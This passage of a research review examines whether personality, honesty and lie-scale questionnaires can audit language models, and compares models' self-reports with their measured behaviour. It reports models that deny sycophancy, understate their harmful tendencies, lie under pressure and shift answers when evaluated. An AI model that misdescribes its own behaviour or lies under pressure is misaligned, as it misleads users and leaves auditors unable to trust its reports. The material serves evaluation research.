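The two indices measure different things, so the higher numbers for rankings aren't evidence that rankings are more reliable. The ranking index is the share of presentations in which a model put two statements in its more frequent order. It can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. The Likert index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between the average answers to forward-keyed items and flipped reverse-keyed items. A model that answered at random would score close to 1, because both averages would be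 close to 4.

The last column, calculated from the Likert index, is more informative. A gap of 4.7 points on a seven-point scale means that Llama 3.1 8B gave much the same answer to opposite statements. The other models had gaps of about one to two points. These gaps look like directional response bias, which a ranking removes because the model can't agree or disagree with everything. But some of the gap may be legitimate, because an AI could reasonably deny both liking and disliking crowds.

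Li and colleagues also say in the abstract that temperature affects forced choice less than the Likert test. But they ran the rankings at 11 temperatures and the Likert test only at zero, so they couldn't compare temperature's effect on the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked the statements consistently at every temperature, while several other models became less stable above 0.7.

The study mainly shows that the profile changes with the format. It can't show whether the rankings were more accurate or less flattering, because the models had no known profile and weren't told to fake.

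The answer format doesn't always matter. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose one of three ways to handle the emotions they showed. When GPT-5.4 instead rated each strategy from 1 to 5, every significant link between traits and strategies kept its direction. For instance, more conscientious characters were less inclined to show their real feelings in both formats. A bias shared by all 50 characters would hardly have affected these links in either format.

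### Faking on request and faking unprompted

A model that gives more flattering answers when told to is following instructions. In people, the ability to fake is worrying because applicants have a motive to use it. In a language model, the size of the shift mostly shows that the model understands which answers look good and can produce them. Han and colleagues had shown this more directly by giving models target scores to hit. A model whose answers barely changed might be more honest, or it might be worse at following instructions.

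The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models give flattering answers without being told to. Both prompts began by telling the model that it would complete a personality questionnaire. If that label made the answers more flattering, as a similar one did for GPT-4, it would have done so under both instructions. It would then have had little effect on the difference between the two sets of answers or on their correlations with the personas' true traits.

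Okada and colleagues say that their measure could also be used without a fake-good instruction, in settings where a model treats a survey as an evaluation. For example, they could keep the 50 personas and replace the instruction with a statement that the model's release depends on its answers. Any shift towards approved answers would then occur without an instruction to fake, and comparing the answers with the personas' known traits would show which had become less accurate.

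Even that experiment would test a model playing someone else. When the prompt describes a persona as "extremely" disagreeable, researchers know how it should answer the questionnaire item "Get back at others". Auditors have no such correct answer to compare with GPT-5's description of itself.

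## Questionnaires about honesty and scales built to catch false answers

A safety auditor would probably most like to ask a model about its own honesty. Psychologists have built two kinds of instrument that seem suited to this. Honesty and integrity scales measure how honest people say they are, and lie scales are designed to detect signs that someone is answering a questionnaire dishonestly.

### How the human scales work

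The HEXACO inventory measures six personality traits, five of them similar to the Big Five. The sixth, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. In people, a high score on this trait often predicts ethical decisions, as Yost, Jain and colleagues note in *Measure what Matters* (2025).

Employers worried about theft use a more direct questionnaire, the overt integrity test. Job applicants answer questions about their attitudes to stealing and cheating at work, and usually about whether they have done either. Lenient attitudes and admissions both lower the score.

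Lie scales are less direct. Crowne and Marlowe's scale lists behaviour that people approve of but rarely manage, and the impression-management half of Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding does much the same.

| Scale | Item | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | "I would be willing to steal a million dollars" (if sure of never getting caught) | Disagree |
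| Honesty-Humility | "Having a lot of money is not especially important to me" | Agree |
| Marlowe-Crowne | "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" | True |
| Balanced Inventory | "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit" | Strong denial |

Respondents rate Honesty-Humility items from 1 to 5, and the stealing item is reverse-keyed. The Marlowe-Crowne scale gives one point for each approved answer, up to 33. The Balanced Inventory uses a seven-point scale, and in Paulhus's usual scoring an item earns a point only for the two most extreme answers in the approved direction.

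A single point on a lie scale is weak evidence of false answers, since some people do admit all their mistakes, but a score of 28 out of 33 would be suspicious.

### Why an honesty score can't vouch for itself

Suppose a company gives its new model the Honesty-Humility items and the model scores 4.9 out of 5. The company can conclude that the model is honest only by assuming that the model answered honestly, which is part of what the test was supposed to establish.

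The approved answers on honesty questionnaires are easy to spot. One HEXACO item reads "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large", and the approved response is obviously to agree. An honest model agrees because the statement is true of it, but a dishonest model that recognises the test also agrees, because agreeing looks good. Both get the same score, so researchers can't use it to distinguish them.

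Probability makes the argument more exact. Call any score above some cut-off a pass. Then

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if dishonest)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass favours honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest models pass 98% of the time and dishonest ones 95%. The ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Among 1,000 models, half of them honest, 490 honest models and 475 dishonest ones would pass.

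| Result | Honest models | Dishonest models | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 490 | 475 | 50.8% |
| Fail | 10 | 25 | 28.6% |

A pass raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 50.8%. An auditor who was already 80% confident would end up at 80.5%.

More items wouldn't necessarily help. If 16 answers were independent and each had a ratio of 1.03, their combined ratio would be about 1.6. But a model that fakes the answer about bribes will presumably fake the one about flattery too, so the other 15 answers add very little. High internal consistency doesn't help either, because a model that systematically fakes its answers would also be consistent.

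The questionnaire's usefulness depends most on how often dishonest respondents pass. If 40% of them did, a pass would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 71%, and the questionnaire would be worth giving. Such scales may work with people because dishonest respondents often fail them. Many people will admit that they want to be rich or that they flatter the boss, perhaps because they see little wrong with it, and the human average on HEXACO traits is only about 3 to 3.5.

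According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that are asked directly almost always deny sycophancy and harmful tendencies, and they understate how often they behave harmfully. A model can answer this way without planning to deceive. If it has learned that AI assistants describe themselves as honest, it will pass an honesty questionnaire however it behaves elsewhere.

The ratio can even fall below 1. A model that occasionally misleads users and admits it when asked would lose points for answering truthfully. If frank models passed 90% of the time and models that hide their faults passed 95%, passing would lower a model's probability of being frank from 50% to 48.6%.

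### High honesty scores in practice

Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 the 100-item HEXACO at three temperatures. It averaged between 4.30 and 4.69 on Honesty-Humility, well above the usual human range, while its other scores were much closer to normal. The paper's subtitle calls GPT-4 "honest, and humble", although the researchers say they are measuring the personality users perceive. The result surprised them because they expected a model trained to predict human writing to score about average, and they wondered whether OpenAI had added something to make it more pleasant.

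Only eight of up to 150 attempts produced usable answers. GPT-4 declined to answer some of the study's questions, saying it was only a machine. Those refusals are arguably franker than the ratings, but they don't count towards the score.

A high score may not be stable. In *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) gave seven models the same inventory twice, five days apart, telling them to pretend to be human. (Six of the seven models were added in a later revision of the paper.) On Honesty-Humility, agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.87 for Llama 3, 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.22 for Mixtral and practically zero for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini. The coefficient compares answers item by item and can be low when a model gives similar answers to most items, so the average scores may have been steadier than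 these figures suggest.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, asked whether the items belong together when a model answers them. They gave the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. People who score high on HEXACO's Honesty-Humility scale should score low on traits such as psychopathy and cruelty.

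| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | +0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | +0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | +0.40 | −0.22 | No variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | +0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

The table shows correlations with Honesty-Humility. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they have the wrong sign, so runs with higher honesty scores also tended to have higher cruelty scores. GPT-4's correlations look more sensible. But when the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers vary together, the groups in both models were mostly arbitrary. One group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. The human answers fell into roughly the expected groups.

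Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits. The first conclusion seems safer than the second, because the 400 runs of each model differed only in temperature and chance, and random variation in one model's answers need not follow the structure of human personality. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis treats a model as a population and wouldn't work if a model is more like one person. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave models different characters to play, the larger tuned models' answers had a much more sensible structure.

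### What a lie scale counts when a model takes it

A lie scale depends on knowing roughly how people behave. Almost everyone has been late for something, so a person who claims never to have been late is probably lying. A language model has no appointments to be late for, so the same claim is literally true of it, or perhaps doesn't apply, but the scale still counts the answer as a sign of faking. Similarly, a model's firm denial that it has ever driven too fast is true, but it adds a point to the model's impression management score.

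The reverse can happen too. A model that says it sometimes breaks the speed limit looks candid, and has just made something up.

When Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) adapted the Marlowe-Crowne scale for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, they dropped 17 of its 33 statements because those concerned emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to language models. Human norms for the full scale can't be used to interpret answers to the remaining 16. Some of those 16 are also doubtful, since a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it might truthfully claim that it always admits its mistakes.

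*Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) avoided this problem by asking GPT-3.5 to pretend that it wasn't an AI. The model took the Balanced Inventory several times over about six weeks. Its impression management score was high compared with human norms, and its self-deception score was low. But on a couple of occasions GPT-3.5 responded that it had made up a persona from positive human traits. If it had, the high impression management score may accurately describe an implausibly virtuous persona.

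Speed's other results are hard to reconcile with a single tendency to fake. GPT-3.5 twice exceeded the limit on an eight-item lie scale in a self-esteem questionnaire, with four suspicious answers on 9 June and three on 10 July. On 12 June it took the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true/false statements, and got the lowest possible score on its Lie scale.

The scoring keys could explain the contradiction. On the self-esteem questionnaire, "like me" answers count as suspicious, whereas on the MMPI-2's Lie scale, only "false" answers do. GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the MMPI-2's items. A respondent that readily agrees will appear dishonest on the first scale and frank on the second.

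The same thing seems to happen in other models. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the MMPI-2 to 41 models, each playing 100 characters. They scaled the results to an average of 50 across models and a standard deviation of 10. Here are the Lie scores of four models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 67 |
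| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 | 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 54 | 38 |

The tuned Falcon answered "true" 96% of the time, so its low Lie score can't be used to judge its candour. It also failed the inventory's separate check for this kind of answering. Llama 2's high Lie score may come from the opposite habit of often answering "false". The tuned Llama 2 also scored below average on 14 of the 15 scales for problems such as anxiety and anger, which could be because it was presenting its characters in a good light or just because it answered "false" more often.

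In the Mistral family, models that scored higher on the inventory's Defensiveness scale did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (correlation −0.89). Vasiliuk and colleagues see a link between the questionnaire and safety, but models with higher Defensiveness scores also did worse across a whole set of benchmarks (−0.86), so they may simply have been less capable.

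High lie scores are common. *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) included the 21-item lie scale from the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire in a set of tests for five models. According to Bodroža and colleagues' summary, nearly all of the models scored above the human sample. In Bodroža and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o scored more than one standard deviation above people on a scale for exaggerating one's competence and status. Such a score is less clearly boastful in a model than it would be in a person, because the model has read more than any human could.

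A lie scale for models would need claims that are known to be false of models. The Over-Claiming Questionnaire, designed for humans, comes close. It asks whether respondents are familiar with various terms, some of which are invented, such as "choraline", so claiming to know one of those is a false answer from a person or a model. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score both times Speed tried this, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it evidently couldn't detect the model's tendency to make things up elsewhere.

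### Work from 2025 and 2026

There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 for a language model taking an overt integrity test. A reasonable guess is that a model would score well, because the attitude questions have obvious approved answers and a model has no employment history that could include misconduct. The evidence that these tests predict theft at work comes from people, so it can't substitute for results from models.

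Some recent studies use narrower questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tells a model that it is about to answer knowledge questions and report its confidence, once immediately and again after a brief consistency check. The model then rates statements from 1 to 7, such as that a "calibrated-confidence strategy would be a sensible choice for me". The approved answer is equally obvious here, but researchers can watch the model do the task it has just described.

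In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions with no socially approved answer. They turned the four parts of Honesty-Humility and 16 other traits and tendencies into scenarios with two options that both sound sensible and competent. Across all 20, the models' choices differed from their questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

This resembles the desirability-matched pairs of Okada and colleagues, but it has a drawback of its own. The dishonesty that worries auditors, such as hiding a failed test from a user, is less sensible than the honest option. A scenario that makes both choices respectable may measure something more like a preference for bluntness or tact.

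The scenarios that Yost and colleagues wrote for models playing police officers have a similar limitation. Each offers six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait, so a model cannot choose both the honest response and the conscientious one.

The circularity remains even when a questionnaire is written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents such a questionnaire as a research tool and warns against using it to certify a model's safety or to choose between models.

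### What the answers can still show

The circularity argument applies to good scores. A bad score can be informative, because a dishonest model has no obvious reason to give itself one. Fails would be rare, but in the invented example a fail cut the probability of honesty from 50% to 29%, a much bigger change than a pass produced.

The interpretation of a failed check depends on why the model failed. It may have misread the reverse-keyed items, favoured one end of the scale or started playing a character. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, and Peereboom and colleagues point out that a researcher who looked only at average scores might have called it unsafe. Speed tested Samson, a chatbot based on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards, which scored zero on impression management and very high on narcissism and psychopathy. Samson's answers might have accurately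 described an unpleasant disposition, or it might equally have been playing an unpleasant person, as ordinary GPT-3.5 did quite well when Speed asked it to.

Specific admissions are more useful than low average scores. If a model answers that it tends to agree with users who are wrong, an auditor can test this. An admission would also stand out because models almost always deny such tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* found that asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement, but the answers then seemed to reflect AI assistants in general.

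Changes in one model's answers between conditions also provide evidence, without the need for human norms. Malberg and colleagues asked models whether each of their 16 statements was true of them, once with a promise of confidentiality and once with a warning that the answer would be public and traceable to the model. A test counted as +1 if the model admitted something undesirable in confidence and denied it in public, and as −1 if it did the reverse. In either case, at least one of the two answers must be false, whatever is true of the model. A statement that is trivially true of a model should get the same answer both times, so it shouldn't affect the score.

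GPT-4o averaged 0.09, a small effect: its switches towards the approved answer outnumbered its switches away from it by nine per hundred tests. But a model that gave the approved answer in both conditions would score zero, so a low score doesn't rule out a strong tendency to give approved answers. It is also unclear whether a promise of confidentiality affects models as it does people. A similar promise made GPT-4.1 mini's simulated survey answers more socially desirable, whereas it usually makes people's answers less so.

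A difference between conditions also has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same condition. In Bodroža and colleagues' study, GPT-4's two sets of Honesty-Humility answers, collected on different dates under otherwise identical conditions, had an agreement of 0.01.

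## Whether self-reports match behaviour

A model's answers alone can't show whether they are accurate, so researchers have started to compare them with the model's behaviour. They collect a self-report, give the model a task that should reveal the same trait, and measure how closely the two match. Most of these comparisons have found little or no relationship, but one found a fairly strong one, mainly when the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

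People's self-reports also predict their behaviour imperfectly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Kocielnik and colleagues, cites human studies in which a broad trait such as agreeableness rarely correlates with a specific behaviour above about 0.20. People's intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. There is little reason to expect a model's questionnaire answers to predict its behaviour much better than that.

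### Personality scores and behaviour on other tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones, and then tested whether the trait scores of 12 tuned models predicted their behaviour. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each took a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, and did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

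- a card game, in which the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and a bad one would cost points and end the game
- a word-sorting test, in which it assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups
- a set of moral dilemmas, in which it answered yes or no, and then answered again after the user took the opposite side
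- a set of factual questions, in which it rated its confidence in each answer twice

The factual questions produced two scores, so there were five measures of behaviour in total. Human studies suggest whether the relationship should be positive or negative for most pairs of trait and behaviour. For example, agreeable people tend to take fewer risks and go along with others more.

About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the answers and the behaviour were somewhat related. But 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction expected from people, which is about what chance would produce. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. It was the only model clearly above 50%, and with 12 models tested, one such result could be luck.

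This test is weaker than it sounds. The researchers looked for associations within each model, across 27 runs that differed only in temperature, random seed and a choice of three bland system prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later varied the same three things in 11 models and checked whether a run's Big Five scores came out the same in a second conversation with matching settings. The correlations were only 0.01 to 0.10, so the small differences between runs were nearly all noise, which can't predict behaviour. A model that generally calls itself agreeable might still be more sycophantic than one that doesn't, but this analysis would miss that because it didn't compare models with each other.

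Han and colleagues also tested much larger differences by telling the models to play a character described in terms such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three wordings of the instruction. They then measured how well self-reports and behaviour identified the runs that included the instruction. Depending on the wording, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was playing the character by between about 37 and 81. The same increase in sycophancy on the moral dilemmas multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. The character therefore had at most a small effect on sycophancy, and no detectable effect with some wordings. Models told to play a similar character with good self-control reported much better self-regulation, but took about as many risks in the card game as the default model.

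An agreeable character can still stand firm on a moral question, and a compassionate one might have reasons to. The dilemmas also allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, so a preference for either word could have hidden part of the effect, much as label preferences distorted the gambling tasks. Still, the contrast is large. A developer who used a questionnaire to check whether a new system prompt had made a model more cautious or less eager to please could see its answers change dramatically when users would notice hardly any difference.

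### Questions about things models do

Big Five scores may have failed to predict behaviour because they average habits that have little to do with each other in a language model. In people, the tendencies to trust others, forgive them and avoid quarrels go together, which is why "agreeableness" is a useful word. They may not go together in a language model. If they don't, a model could report each of them accurately and still get an agreeableness score that predicts nothing.

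To test whether models' self-reports match their behaviour, Contreras wrote 300 items about how language models behave for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and others cover refusing harmless requests, hedging, apologizing and agreeing with users. Of these, 240 were Likert items, and the other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times in fresh contexts. Contreras used the Likert answers to find groups of items whose scores correlated across models, and kept 100 items in five groups.

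To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all the responses except those from their own developers' models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Tendency | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and model judges | People's ratings and model judges |
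|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stay within the request, withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Be original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

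Human and model judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions agreed with neither, on average. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so even a moderate average correlation is unlikely.

Unreliable ratings explain only a little of this. Random error in the ratings lowers any correlation with them, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them no higher than the square root of their reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the ceiling was about 0.79, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it well above average.

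Verbosity is the partial exception. Its ratings were less reliable, which limited the possible correlation to about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of that limit, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words in a model's responses (0.12). If the self-reports do reflect something about this habit, it seems to be a tendency to add things nobody asked for rather than to write at length.

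These results answer most of the objection that human traits don't fit models. Models do refuse borderline requests, observers can see them do it, and the items asked about it in plain terms. If the answers still don't match the models' behaviour, the human vocabulary can't be the reason. I think a little of the objection remains, because the five groups came from patterns in the models' answers rather than their behaviour. Responsiveness, for example, draws on 11 of the 12 tendencies that Contreras originally set out to measure, and looks rather like a general claim to be a good assistant.

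It is also the only tendency on which self-reports agreed with the model judges' ratings. The correlation was 0.53, significantly higher than the correlation with people's ratings (p = .04, uncorrected for multiple tests). Differences in length and formatting didn't explain this. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against another model's ratings might therefore conclude that it worked.

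### Advice that follows from a statement, or doesn't

Contreras matched broad tendencies to a small set of requests. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead matched individual statements to situations written to test them. They took 155 items from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that other people do so. This avoids asking a model about feelings it may not have.

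A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, in which a user has to choose between an action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. Ten more people chose the action they preferred. In one scenario, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking.

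Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, and separately asked them for advice on the scenarios, 20 times each. Every model rated itself below 4 on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-reports also gave little indication of which models would be more impulsive, empathetic or assertive. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably lead to advice that followed it, and for some traits the relationship was negative. The paper presents these comparisons as plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say whether the relationship was weaker or somewhat stronger than Contreras's 0.09.

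The comparison used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. The researchers wanted to exclude cases where one answer was plainly right, since a model can sensibly recommend thinking before acting and still tell someone to leave a burning building. But this also removed the cases in which general advice is most useful. A person who believes in thinking things over might choose either option in a real dilemma. However, the match got worse when the researchers put the other scenarios back, which makes this objection less serious.

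The impulsiveness result depends on the threshold for calling a model impulsive. 50% isn't a neutral threshold, because the share of impulsive choices depends on how tempting the author made them. A better standard is how often people chose the impulsive action, which was about 42% of the time across all the scenarios. Models above 50% were therefore probably more impulsive than the human raters, although the 42% isn't for the same subset of scenarios. The instructions also forced models to pick one action in no more than two sentences. Without those instructions, most models would have discussed both actions, which might have fitted their cautious self-descriptions better.

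### When the questions name the task

The strongest evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who suspected that earlier studies had asked the wrong questions. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists developed to predict specific actions from a person's attitude to the action, the social pressure to do it, their control over it and their intention to do it. An item might ask whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

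The 11 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did versions of the earlier study's four tasks. For each task, the questions described one of two policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. With 27 settings and two policies, each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. The prompts did not instruct the models to be consistent.

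When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation for the card game, the moral dilemmas and the factual questions was 0.40, which is within the human range. Under the same conditions, the correlation for Big Five scores was at most 0.07. The researchers then ran the questions and the tasks in separate conversations, which is closer to how an auditor would use a questionnaire.

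| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations | Repeatability of self-report | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (factual questions) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (moral dilemmas) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk (card game) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (word sorting) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

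The last two columns compare a model's answers, or its behaviour, in the two arrangements.

For sycophancy, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The questions themselves had been changing the behaviour. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave in to the user on the dilemmas 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after questions about independent judgement. Even a Big Five inventory, which doesn't mention the task, lowered the rate to 17%. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same chat could therefore find none in a model that normally gives in more than half the time.

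Self-reports matched behaviour best for honesty, but the correlation of 0.53 is weaker evidence than it appears. Three models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B) had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. The researchers also used different standards to score behaviour for the two policies, which were to report well-calibrated confidence and to keep confidence stable. When they plotted the results from shared conversations, the points formed two clumps, one per policy, with no steady trend inside either. A model can therefore get a high correlation by preferring one policy and happening to score better on that policy's measure, so the two clumps provide much less evidence than 54 independent observations would.

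The card game doesn't have this problem. Its results showed a trend within each policy as well as between them, and comparing matched runs under the two policies raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.46. That was in a shared conversation, however, and the correlation across separate conversations was only 0.12.

The negative result for implicit bias probably has the same source as the clumps. Models seem to have endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly than quick, intuitive sorting, but they sorted words in the same stereotyped way whichever policy the questions described, so they did worst by the standard they endorsed most. The researchers compare this to people who try to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. I find the simpler account more convincing because the sorting hardly changed.

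For some models, self-reports correlated negatively with behaviour on other tasks too. In a shared conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was −0.73 for honesty and −0.40 for sycophancy, and averaged −0.53 over all four tasks. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B averaged about −0.1, which could be chance. Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average, of about 0.65 each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose to 0.10, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The averages for GPT-4o mini (−0.18), Qwen2.5 72B (−0.25) and DeepSeek V3.1 (−0.29) were also negative. These averages include the implicit-bias task, which lowers them.

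The researchers also gave the models 30 different characters to play, hoping that a stable identity would restore the relationship between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. The characters' self-reports became more repeatable, but the correlation for honesty fell to 0.38 and the correlation for sycophancy only reached 0.09. The relationship did not return in any of the nine models where it had disappeared.

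An auditor should ask about the exact behaviour of interest and test that behaviour in a separate conversation. Even then, a match between self-report and behaviour for one model or task is only weak evidence of a match for another.

### What these tasks mean by honesty

Both of these studies, from the same group at Caltech, measure "honesty" using two confidence ratings, from 0 to 10, that a model gives for each factual answer. The model gives the second rating after seeing the question and its answer again. In Han and colleagues' version, half of the questions were about invented people or things, to test whether the model would claim to know about them.

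The first rating measures calibration. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. Kocielnik and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single answer is

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The second rating measures consistency, meaning how closely the model's two ratings agree.

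Calibration and consistency are both useful to know about, but neither is sincerity, which is saying what one believes. A model that is certain an invented treaty was signed in 1848, and says so with a confidence of 10, is badly calibrated but sincere. Another model might give well-calibrated confidence ratings on trivia questions and then hide a failed test from a user. Consistency has even less to do with sincerity, because a model that answered 10 every time would be perfectly consistent whatever it believed. The correlation of 0.67 therefore can't support the claim that models accurately report whether they lie.

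Measuring whether a model's statement is sincere requires evidence of what the model believes, beyond the statement itself. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues put a model in a situation where a false statement would be useful and record what it says. They also ask about the same fact in separate, neutral conversations, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

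A model would be lying if it said in a neutral conversation that a company had withdrawn a drug for safety reasons and then, acting as the company's press officer, told a journalist that the company hadn't. If the model told the journalist this because it wrongly believed that the drug was still on sale, it would be honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

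The method assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, although that is also just something the model said. And when the model is instructed to act as a press officer, a false statement may show obedience or role-play more than a general willingness to deceive. Still, a test like this is a much more direct check on a questionnaire than confidence ratings are. If models with higher Honesty-Humility scores lied less often under pressure, that would be some evidence that the questionnaire measures honesty.

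### Why words and behaviour might differ

Social desirability bias would produce a gap between a model's self-reports and its behaviour, but several other things can too, so the gap alone doesn't prove the bias.

Self-reports may not match behaviour because the behaviour is too unstable to predict. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy in one arrangement was unrelated to sycophancy in the other (−0.02), though the self-reports were fairly repeatable (0.59). If a model gives in to users in one context and not in another, no single description of it will be right in both. Instability wouldn't explain the implicit-bias results, where the behaviour was almost perfectly repeatable.

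A model may also lack accurate information about its own behaviour. Its training data includes a lot of text about AI assistants, including older ones, and training teaches it to produce certain kinds of response, but training doesn't have to check the model's descriptions of itself against those responses. The model could therefore describe itself wrongly even without a bias towards flattering answers.

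A third possibility is that question format matters more than the difference between words and behaviour. Contreras used Likert items and multiple-choice scenarios, both self-reports covering the same 12 tendencies, but the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −0.07). Contreras suggests that a rating scale may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. Format presumably also explains some of the mismatch between self-reports and behaviour.

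Low correlations between models are especially weak evidence of flattery. An exaggeration shared by every model wouldn't change their ranking, so flattery lowers the correlation only if some models flatter themselves more than others. Suppose that a self-report is the model's true tendency plus an unrelated amount of flattery, with standard deviations of σₜ and σ_f across models. Then

correlation = σₜ / √(σₜ² + σ_f²)

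After correction for unreliability, Contreras's five correlations average about 0.15. For flattery alone to lower a perfect correlation to 0.15, it would have to vary between models more than six times as much as the behaviour does. That could happen if the models behaved very similarly, but it seems more likely that something else also lowered the correlations.

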